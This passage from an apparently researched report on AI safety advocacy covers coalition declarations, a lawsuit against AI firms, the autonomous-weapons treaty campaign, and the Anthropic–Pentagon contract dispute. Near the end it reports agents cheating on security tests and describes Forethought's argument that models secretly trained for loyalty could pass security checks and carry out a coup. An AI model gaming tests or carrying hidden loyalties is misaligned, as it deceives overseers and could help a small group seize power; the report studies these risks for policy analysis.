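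The declaration does not use the word "extinction". Its preamble warns that companies want to replace people as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and decisions. It also lists risks to national security, prosperity, civil liberties, democratic government, childhood, family and faith. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, introduced the declaration by talking about AI systems that had harmed children.

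ControlAI's statement for British parliamentarians did the opposite, keeping the word "extinction" and leaving out the ban, so politicians who might have balked at a ban could sign it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* attracted a wider range of organisations, listing the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders alongside PauseAI and ControlAI. This is the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind, since a teachers' union and PauseAI can support the same ban for different reasons.

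The weakness of such an agreement is that nobody knows how hard each member would fight for each principle. Signers say only that they "agree with the spirit" of the 33 principles. A union that signed because of jobs might accept a law that protected jobs but allowed work on superintelligence to continue, and a church might accept a similar law that protected families. The declaration also takes no position on whether federal rules should override state ones, a question that divided supporters of regulation three months later.

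Aguirre later co-founded a separate alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member organisations, including ARI. The coalition says it wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its five areas of work include coordinating policy, developing alternative AI systems and cooperating with countries other than the United States and China. None of them involves seeking a ban on superintelligence. This could be an early case of the drift Leicht predicted, but the Future of Life Institute still campaigns for a ban under its own name. It may instead have chosen to pursue different goals through different organisations.

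### The lawsuit to freeze new models

In November, three of the declaration's signers (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) went much further and joined the Irreplaceable Education Fund in suing five AI companies. According to the Associated Press, they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

The complaint brings extinction back into the argument. It says no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all", and warns that the companies' plans could lead to a permanent loss of human control. A consumer group and a child-safety group have therefore signed a document that states the safety community's central fear, the opposite of what we would expect from coalition capture. One of the four plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, is a safety group and may have supplied some of this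 language, but the others were free to leave it out, as the declaration had.

The legal claims are more ordinary. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, such as computer systems. A judge could accept those claims on the evidence of this year's hacking without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. The judge could then order better security for tests but refuse to freeze development. Consumer groups might reasonably call that a victory, but the plaintiffs most worried about superintelligence would gain very little.

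The plaintiffs also say they have had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the threats from new models. This looks like the displacement that critics of extinction warnings have feared since 2023, and the organisations reporting it work on consumer protection and children's safety. However, they had a legal reason to say so, because a nonprofit that sues under this law has to show that the companies' conduct caused it a loss.

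## The campaign against autonomous weapons

Besides its recent American alliances, the Future of Life Institute has supported an older international campaign for a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets. The campaign began outside AI safety groups. Academics formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012, and a coalition of nongovernmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. By 2020 the coalition had 160 member groups in 66 countries. The institute was not formally a member but wanted the same treaty.

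The safety community's main contribution was to bring in AI researchers. On July 28, 2015, the institute announced an open letter at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to GBH's *researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). The signers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) also lists two of the centre's founders, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, who were better known for their concern about existential risk. By the institute's count, 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people had signed when Stop Killer Robots (2015) reprinted the letter. The total has since passed 34,000.

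The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is mainly about an arms race. The signers argued that if one major power pushed ahead, the others would follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would eventually get them. The signers wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The ban would not cover cruise missiles or drones whose targets a person chooses. The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction.

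Sauer (2016) observed a year later, in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, that the letter had brought the subject a lot of press coverage. In 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Russell's advice. It shows swarms of tiny drones that identify people by their faces and kill them with explosive charges.

This work was a small share of the safety community's effort. The institute is the only one of the eight organisations compared earlier that has a programme on weapons, and the grants that Coefficient Giving highlighted in 2026 went to other work. In 2022, Christian Ruhl reviewed the field for donors in Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* and found it under-studied and short of money. Some people in effective altruism opposed the work outright. Soon after Musk and more than 100 experts asked the United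 Nations for a ban in August 2017, Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* urged the movement not to put effort into it.

### A rehearsal for governing advanced AI

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute tried to win over the sceptics with a long essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020). He argued that autonomous weapons are an early test of whether the world can govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In both cases, he argued, rivals feel pressure to race, governments and armed forces get involved, secrecy is likely, and people may fail to predict or control the systems. Early versions of both are dangerous because they perform badly, and later versions because they perform well.

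Aguirre expects that avoiding a dangerous race to AGI will require agreements between states that distrust each other, and the support of their militaries. The institutions for this are unlikely to appear quickly. Bodies that already work on AI rules, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military matters because that makes agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part. He thought autonomous weapons that target people were the best place to start. Few companies were making money from them, AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race, and 73 per cent of people in a European poll commissioned by Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty. An agreement on which decisions states will not hand over to a machine would set a precedent for limits on more capable AI.

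Verification is another similarity between limiting autonomous weapons and limiting advanced AI, though Aguirre did not include it in his list. An inspector can count missiles but may not be able to tell, by looking, a drone that picks its own targets from one that waits for a human command, because the difference is in the software. States that agreed to limit advanced AI would also have to check what each other's software could do.

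A critic on the forum doubted that the landmine treaty had taught much about coordinating on AGI. He thought states could more easily practise coordinating on civilian AI or supercomputers. Aguirre answered that agreements on such subjects would prove little, because armed forces care less about them. The critic also thought a complete ban would waste an opportunity, since armies need reliable systems and could learn to build them safely. Aguirre pointed out that hardly anyone wants to ban defensive or non-lethal systems, so armies would still have plenty of systems to practise on.

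This exchange shows a problem with the rehearsal argument. States learn most from agreements that restrict something their armed forces want, but they are least likely to reach those agreements.

### Escalation and cheap mass killing

Aguirre also thinks the weapons could lead to catastrophe directly. An army wants to know how its own weapons will behave, but an enemy with autonomous weapons can exploit any predictable behavior, so each side has a reason to make its weapons less predictable. Each side also wants its weapons to react faster than the other's. The result could be a clash that nobody foresaw and people are too slow to stop, which at worst could lead to nuclear war.

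Aguirre supports this with a calculation about a single war. Suppose *n* soldiers would die in it, and it has a probability *p* of becoming a nuclear war that kills *N* people. Replacing the soldiers with machines spares them but raises the probability to *q*. On average, the machines save lives only if *n* is larger than (*q* − *p*) × *N*. He puts *n* at tens of thousands at most and *N* at 1 to 7 billion. With 50,000 soldiers' deaths and 1 billion nuclear deaths, the machines cause more deaths on average than they prevent if they raise the probability by more than 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000.

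The critic looked at all wars instead. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so cutting that number by a quarter through automation would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. Aguirre had cited estimates of 0.5 to 20 per cent for the chance of nuclear war between great powers in the next few decades. At the low end of his figures, the expected death toll from nuclear war is 5 million, and automation would have to raise the chance of such a war by about 13 per cent of its current level to offset the lives saved. At the high end, the expected toll is 1.4 billion, and an increase of about 0.05 per cent of the current level would be enough.

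So the argument depends on how much autonomous weapons change the chance of nuclear war, and neither man had a measurement of that. Aguirre used a 10 per cent increase as an illustration, which the critic thought too pessimistic. The critic added that a skirmish between machines might be easier to settle than one that killed soldiers. That seems reasonable if a patrol drone is lost, but less so if the machines were guarding something vital to a government, such as its nuclear forces.

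The other direct danger is mass killing by a small group. Aguirre estimated that a factory could make tiny armed drones for about $100 each. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, killing one person would cost $400 and killing 100,000 would cost $40 million. He classes these drones as weapons of mass destruction because one person could order such an attack without an army. They could also single out an ethnic group and leave buildings intact, which he thinks would make people more willing to use them than nuclear weapons.

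The critic objected that drones at that price flew only about 100 metres, and that models with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. An attack launched from one shipping container would take perhaps half an hour to spread 10 kilometres, and most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles. The critic also argued that building hundreds of thousands of drones would take an industrial effort beyond any terrorist group. These objections are fairly convincing about terrorists but much less so about a government that wants to kill part of its own population, since it would have the factories and the time.

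### The case against a ban

None of these dangers amounts to human extinction on its own. Aguirre called the cheap drones "a nascent catastrophic risk", and Founders Pledge describes autonomous weapons as a "threat multiplier" that could make great-power war or an unsafe AI race more likely. A superintelligent AI might seize such weapons, but it could presumably also hack other systems or manipulate people, so a treaty would offer little protection against it. An advocate who cares only about extinction therefore has to justify the campaign by its indirect and less certain effects on war and the AI race.

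Opponents of a ban also worry that it would bind only scrupulous countries. Most of the public pressure has been in Western democracies, where engineers can refuse military work and newspapers report it when they do. Aguirre dismissed this as a straw man, because a treaty would bind every country that joined. He added that American policy already largely ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons, so by arguing against a treaty, the United States was restraining only itself. The critic replied that campaigners who turn the English-speaking public against these weapons before any treaty exists are in effect asking for one-sided restraint. This is a good objection to the film and the letter, which reached people in London and California more easily than anyone in Moscow, but a weaker one to diplomacy.

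Some opponents of the campaign argue that machines could make war less deadly. A machine does not panic, take revenge or commit rape, and an army is unlikely to buy one that can't tell enemy soldiers from its own. Removing soldiers from the battlefield might make governments more willing to fight, but wars would have to become much more common before total deaths rose. If civilians are half the dead in a typical war, and both sides replaced all their soldiers, the number of wars would have to more than double. If civilians are three-quarters of the dead, it would have to rise by more than a third.

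The calculation assumes that both sides have autonomous weapons and that each war kills as many civilians as before. If only one side has them, the other side's soldiers still die, so a much smaller increase in the number of wars would cancel the gain. The benefit of precision also depends on who chooses the targets, because the same ability to spare civilians would let a government single out a minority.

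Aguirre had also heard people say that campaigning on weapons would antagonise the US military and reduce advocates' influence on other matters. He called this "terribly misguided", arguing that limits on the weapons would make the United States safer and that the American government contains many groups with different interests. There is little evidence either way. The institute had been campaigning on weapons for ten years when a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signed its call to prohibit superintelligence, so the campaign had not put off everyone in security policy. But retired officers have more freedom than serving ones, and nobody knows how many officials have quietly avoided the institute.

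### Why landmines and lasers were easier to ban

Stop Killer Robots drew many of its people and methods from the campaign that won the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had made much use of them. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines or blinding lasers.

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons |
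|---|---|---|---|
| Injury people can picture | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None particular to them |
| Military value | Low | Armies thought it high, but studies disputed this | High and growing |
| How to recognise one | By what the laser is designed to do | By sight | Often impossible from outside |
| Use before the ban | Very little | Worldwide | Disputed |
| Where states agreed | Inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Outside it | Talks continue inside it |
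| Major powers | The United States came to support the ban | China, India and Russia stayed away | Russia and the United States resist binding rules |

To prepare for the laser ban, the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, which helped persuade governments that blinding soldiers was inhumane. Everyone could imagine going blind, and armies could easily do without the weapon. Even so, the United States and Britain insisted on a narrow text, which covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but not lasers that do so by accident.

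Landmines were already in wide use, so campaigners had to change how people saw an ordinary weapon. They collected figures from field hospitals, exhibited photographs of victims and published lists of the governments that objected. After a review conference of the weapons convention produced only weak rules, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a separate treaty and let them decide by a two-thirds majority. They finished in 14 months. Most countries that refused to join have also largely stopped using and trading the mines.

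Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no such photographs. The name "killer robots" is memorable, but it makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which helps governments that say regulation is premature. An army can also add autonomy to almost any weapon by changing its software, so it is hard to define the dangerous systems without including acceptable ones.

Campaigners usually argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this implies the weapons become acceptable once they can make that distinction. They would put human dignity first, arguing that it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone, however accurate it is. But the dignity argument has little to do with escalation, the danger that matters most to people who fear catastrophe, which could come from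 machines that attack only each other.

A treaty could also require human control over every weapon instead of banning a category. Diplomats would not have to define an autonomous weapon, but they would have to define what a person must know and decide before a weapon fires, and compliance would be just as hard to verify.

The campaign against autonomous weapons has also been more patient than the landmine campaign. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots' Has Just Been Cleared* notes that campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left the Geneva convention after a single failed attempt. Campaigners against autonomous weapons stayed for two rounds of review conferences over ten years, partly because of the pandemic, and were still there for another review conference in November 2026.

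### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Support for a treaty was broad before the conference began. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Peru's ambassador had drafted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of two years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to finish in one year. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

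But the convention works by consensus. Løvold (2026), writing for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the mandate shrank. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the draft included alternatives to "negotiate", such as "consider and formulate". On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed.

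After 13 years of talks, the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. They can now start drafting rules, but have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that states had settled for just talking about the issue while the weapons "enable atrocities".

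Russia and the United States had both worked to weaken an expert report on the weapons in September, but their positions differed somewhat. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. The United States largely prefers to let each country set its own controls under the existing laws of war, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia's refusals in the last hours make it look like the main obstacle, but because of them the United States never had to say whether it would have blocked a stronger text alone.

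Nine days after the conference, Pentagon officials issued a memo on a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. Congress has to authorise the new command, although according to the memo the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if it does not. The word "autonomous" is used loosely, since the published details concern drones in general and give no indication that machines will choose human targets. Still, the command should be operating before the diplomats' deadline, and it will have staff, suppliers and a budget to protect.

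### The prospects for a treaty

In 2020 Aguirre called these weapons the "easiest possible opportunity" for military powers to cooperate on AI. If he was right, the result in Geneva is a bad sign for harder cases such as superintelligence. But the weapons no longer look like the easy case, because the Pentagon's plans suggest that his critic was right to predict that agreement would become more difficult as they became more useful in battle. A treaty on superintelligence could be easier in one respect, since a government might fear losing control of its own system as well as facing a rival's. It might also be harder, because the first country to build superintelligence could expect a much larger advantage.

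States that want binding rules can still copy the landmine campaign and write a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, without Russia or the United States. Such a treaty could make the weapons disreputable and restrict trade in them, which might keep cheap drones away from warlords and smaller dictatorships. It would do little about escalation between great powers if they stayed out. It would also offer little practice at getting rival military powers to agree, which Aguirre wanted as a rehearsal for AGI.

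A safety group with a small budget is unlikely to change much by finding a 99th supporter for a binding treaty, because a lack of supporters is not what stopped the talks. In 2022, Founders Pledge advised donors against concentrating on a legal ban. It recommended research on how the weapons affect nuclear stability, direct talks between the states most likely to use them, and confidence-building measures (modest steps such as exchanging information or agreeing how to handle an incident). These measures need the consent of a few governments instead of 128, and a country can accept them without giving up a weapon. They would also address escalation more directly than a ban on weapons that target people. The United States and Russia would still have to agree to them, but they would be committing to much less than they refused in Geneva.

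## Surveillance, defence contracts and the state as a source of risk

Safety advocates want governments to restrain AI companies, and security officials are often the most willing to listen. But defence and intelligence agencies also buy AI to find targets and monitor people. An advocate who persuades them that AI is dangerous may get stricter rules for companies, or may convince them that they should control such a powerful technology themselves.

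### The security argument

Security ministries already have to prevent biological attacks, protect computer networks and keep up with hostile states. If a model could help an amateur make a pathogen or a criminal break into a power company's systems, officials have a reason to test it before release, whatever they think about superintelligence. This argument probably helped safety groups win over people such as Lord Browne, the former British defence secretary, and the retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

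The security argument has helped to win some policies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. President Trump later rescinded the order. Britain's AI Safety Institute has lasted longer, but in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is a small, clear case of security displacing other concerns, although ministers chose the new focus.

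Rivalry with China is a less reliable argument. It works for measures that slow China down, such as limits on chip exports, but works badly for measures that would slow American developers, as the Senate hearing on rogue agents showed. An official who believes the leader in AI will have a military advantage also has a good reason to buy more AI.

### AI Now's critique

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the technology industry, think this way of arguing has made military AI more dangerous. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compares it with how engineers have traditionally handled nuclear power and weapons systems.

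Those engineers begin with how much risk society will accept. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave others to decide which are acceptable. Engineers then have to show that a particular system, used for a particular purpose, stays within the limit. One common scale grades safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. The weakest level allows failure 1 to 10 per cent of the time, and the strictest allows 0.001 to 0.01 per cent.

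Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of setting their own limits and changing what gets tested. Developers measure what a general-purpose model can do, or whether it follows human intentions, instead of how often a specific system fails in use. Aviation regulators would not certify "vehicles in general" this way. The Pentagon took the same approach in Task Force Lima, its project for assessing generative AI, and then set up a unit for rapid experimentation. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an arms race with China and of existential risk made these lower standards seem acceptable.

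In a separate post, the AI Now Institute argues that the most serious uses of AI are missing from the AI safety debate. Its main examples are Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel used to select targets in Gaza. The institute wants a moratorium on military AI until developers can show that such systems are safe and lawful.

The reporting on Lavender supports the complaint about low standards better than the explanation for them. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target and knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently. If the officers are right, the army decided whom to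 kill using a system with about the highest error rate that the weakest engineering safety level allows. The comparison is rough because that scale is for devices that prevent accidents. By the officers' account, the army wanted targets faster, and nothing they said suggests that fear of superintelligence or a new definition of "safety" led it to accept that error rate.

The explanation is more plausible for the Pentagon's use of commercial models, which really are general-purpose products. Khlaaf and Myers West quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend such models for operational use. But officials had been warned. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, points out that Task Force Lima itself listed problems including invented answers, security weaknesses and limited evaluation methods, and urged leaders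 to use generative AI only where it was suitable.

Safety researchers can reply that their tests serve a different purpose. A failure rate from normal use reveals little about what a terrorist could get out of a model, and nobody can measure the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. An army needs both kinds of test. The charge of silence is too broad, because the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on weapons. It is fairer as a criticism of how the safety community as a whole spends its money.

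### The dispute over Claude

In 2026 Anthropic, a safety-minded AI company, tried to limit what the US government did with its model Claude. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

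Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the appeals court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the term.

Amodei refused on February 26 because of concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, not because he opposed military AI. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are not reliable enough to run them. This objection is close to AI Now's point about fitness for a particular purpose. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans'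 movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore not prevent mass surveillance.

According to Amodei, the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems if Anthropic kept its limits. He said it had also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for foreign adversaries, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. Biden had relied on the same act to require safety reports, so a power that advocates welcome under one president can be used to remove safeguards under the next.

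On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on March 3. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

The department's main worry was that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". Thayer (2026) made the department's case more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier of critical AI keeps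 control over lawful military uses.

That is a good reason to choose another supplier. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the department was free to pick its contractors and negotiate terms, but objected to the department's use of a law against sabotage to settle a contract dispute. The designation also kept other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

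### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the department had relied on two laws.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement statute with a narrower definition of supply chain risk | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
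| Main ruling | August 27: set the designation aside | September 25: upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |
| Main reason | The government retaliated against protected speech and gave Anthropic no hearing beforehand | A supplier that can alter its product may be a risk even if its motives are good |
| Position in late November | Designation set aside; appeals may take years | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

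Judge Rita Lin called the government's evidence "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security.

The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower law, but it thought the 2018 act was concerned with what Anthropic did to Claude, regardless of motive. The company shapes the model's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep the old one forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the act as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open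 enforcement of limits that the government disliked. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to hear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse expects the full court to agree to hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

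### Whether safety arguments helped the Pentagon

Some commentators thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. The Takshashila Institution argues that AI companies spent years comparing their technology to nuclear weapons, and that an elected government has a better claim than a company to control such a technology. The investor Marc Andreessen accused people who had supported government control of AI of abandoning the idea as soon as it happened.

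Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and has long called for more government oversight, replied that it matters what a government does with its control. Someone can support letting fire chiefs close streets and still object when one demands bribes to reopen them. He also doubted that fear of AI's power explained the Pentagon's conduct. Officials with that fear would presumably have dealt with the whole industry, but the Pentagon punished one company and offered contracts to its competitors.

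Wiblin is right about motive, as far as the court records show. The department complained about a contract term and a supplier's influence over its software, and neither complaint depends on comparing AI to nuclear weapons. But a different safety argument helped the department. Advocates often tell politicians that developers don't fully understand their own models. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was still unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Both later ruled for the department, though their concern would apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

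### Who took part, and what changed

The Future of Life Institute supported Anthropic on the day the deadline expired. In its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI for defending the two limits. He added that people's rights should not depend on a company's internal policy, and asked lawmakers to put the limits into law. OpenAI's subsequent agreement with the Pentagon strengthened his case for legislation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reported that the agreement allowed autonomous "kill chains", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. OpenAI said its terms prohibited domestic surveillance, but sceptics thought the wording was too vague to ensure that.

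Other safety advocates criticised the designation too. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former under secretary of the Army, called it a dangerous precedent in Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that parts of Hegseth's announcement exceeded his authority. The same issue criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI.

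Few safety organisations seem to have gone to court. The Clearinghouse's docket for the Washington case lists supporting briefs from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, the American Federation of Teachers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists none from the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, ControlAI, PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

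None of the five appears to have explained its absence. They may have lacked lawyers, or thought that the civil liberties groups were handling the case well enough. Organisations that want to stop frontier development may also see who gets to use Claude as a secondary question. Or they may not have wanted to look like Anthropic's allies. A commenter on Wiblin's essay knew nobody in effective altruism who had sided with the government, but worried that many were becoming uncritical supporters of the company.

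Wiblin cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use as to favour letting the military use AI however it wants. The poll shows that Anthropic's position was popular, but without an earlier poll for comparison, it is hard to say whether the dispute changed public opinion. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter supporting the limits, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the number at nearly 1,000.

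Feiner (2026) reported for The Verge that Senator Elissa Slotkin had introduced a bill in Congress to limit the Pentagon's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and that Senator Adam Schiff had begun drafting one to keep humans in charge of life-and-death decisions. So far, the courts have had more effect than these proposals. Unless the full appeals court steps in, the Washington ruling lets a defence secretary exclude a supplier that openly enforces its own safety limits, which makes such limits riskier for every AI company that wants military work.

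### AI-enabled coups

People usually object to military and surveillance uses of AI because of civil liberties or the laws of war. Forethought, an Oxford research group, has given a reason to also count these uses as an existential risk. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

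Their argument starts from the fact that seizing power has always required help from many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways it could happen:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to the leader.
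- The head of an AI project secretly trains its models to be loyal to that person. The models pass security tests, spread through the armed forces and later carry out a coup.
- A few executives or officials keep the most capable models for themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design until nobody can stop them.

A group that took power in this way might also be able to keep it, because it would have little to fear from strikes or mutinies. It could then become the kind of permanent repressive regime that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count as an existential catastrophe.

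Anthropic's two limits therefore bear on the risk of dictatorship as well as on privacy and the conduct of war. Mass surveillance would help a would-be dictator find opponents, and autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on them. But Forethought's argument only partly favours the company, since AI developers could plant secret loyalties themselves. The Washington judges' worry that Anthropic can reshape Claude with each new version is therefore reasonable, whatever Hegseth's motives. Davidson and his colleagues propose auditing models for secret loyalties and having governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Driving out a supplier for refusing an order makes the remaining suppliers less independent, because they learn not to refuse.

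The strongest reason for doubt is that today's AI is too unreliable to run a coup. In July, for example, agents cheated on OpenAI's security tests. A takeover by loyal machines becomes possible only if developers learn to make very capable AI obey, and if they fail, loss of control is the more urgent danger. But a dictator can also use obedient AI, so alignment research could reduce one existential risk while adding to another, unless models also learn to refuse illegal orders. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either risk.

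Funders could act on Forethought's argument without moving most of their money. Researchers who already look for deception in models could also look for deliberately planted loyalties. Much of the extra work would fall to lawyers and military procurement experts, whom a technical safety organisation may lack. Groups that now leave surveillance to civil liberties organisations would have their own reason to support a bill like Slotkin's. The change would do nothing to make chatbots safer for children.

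The bigger effect would be on what advocates ask governments for. The FRONTIER Act and the "kill switch" bill would each let officials halt a dangerous model. Either could help stop a rogue system, but an administration could also use it to pressure a company that refused to work on surveillance. An advocate worried about coups would want a judge to review orders to halt a model quickly and Congress to be told of every one. Such an advocate would also be wary of putting all frontier development into one government project, which might end the race between companies but would give a few officials exclusive access to the most powerful models. Security officials are unlikely to welcome such conditions, so advocates who insist on them may lose some of the access they gained through the security argument.

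## What nuclear and biological arms control suggest

Campaigners and officials who tried to restrain dangerous technologies in the past used much the same arguments as AI safety advocates do now. Some warned of annihilation, some talked about children's health, and others told their own government that a weapon did not serve its interests. The table lists seven attempts between 1946 and 2017.

| Case | Theme used | Who was persuaded | What was won | What was left out |
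|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Annihilation | Many scientists, much of the American public and, for a while, the US government | An official American offer to give up the bomb | Soviet consent |
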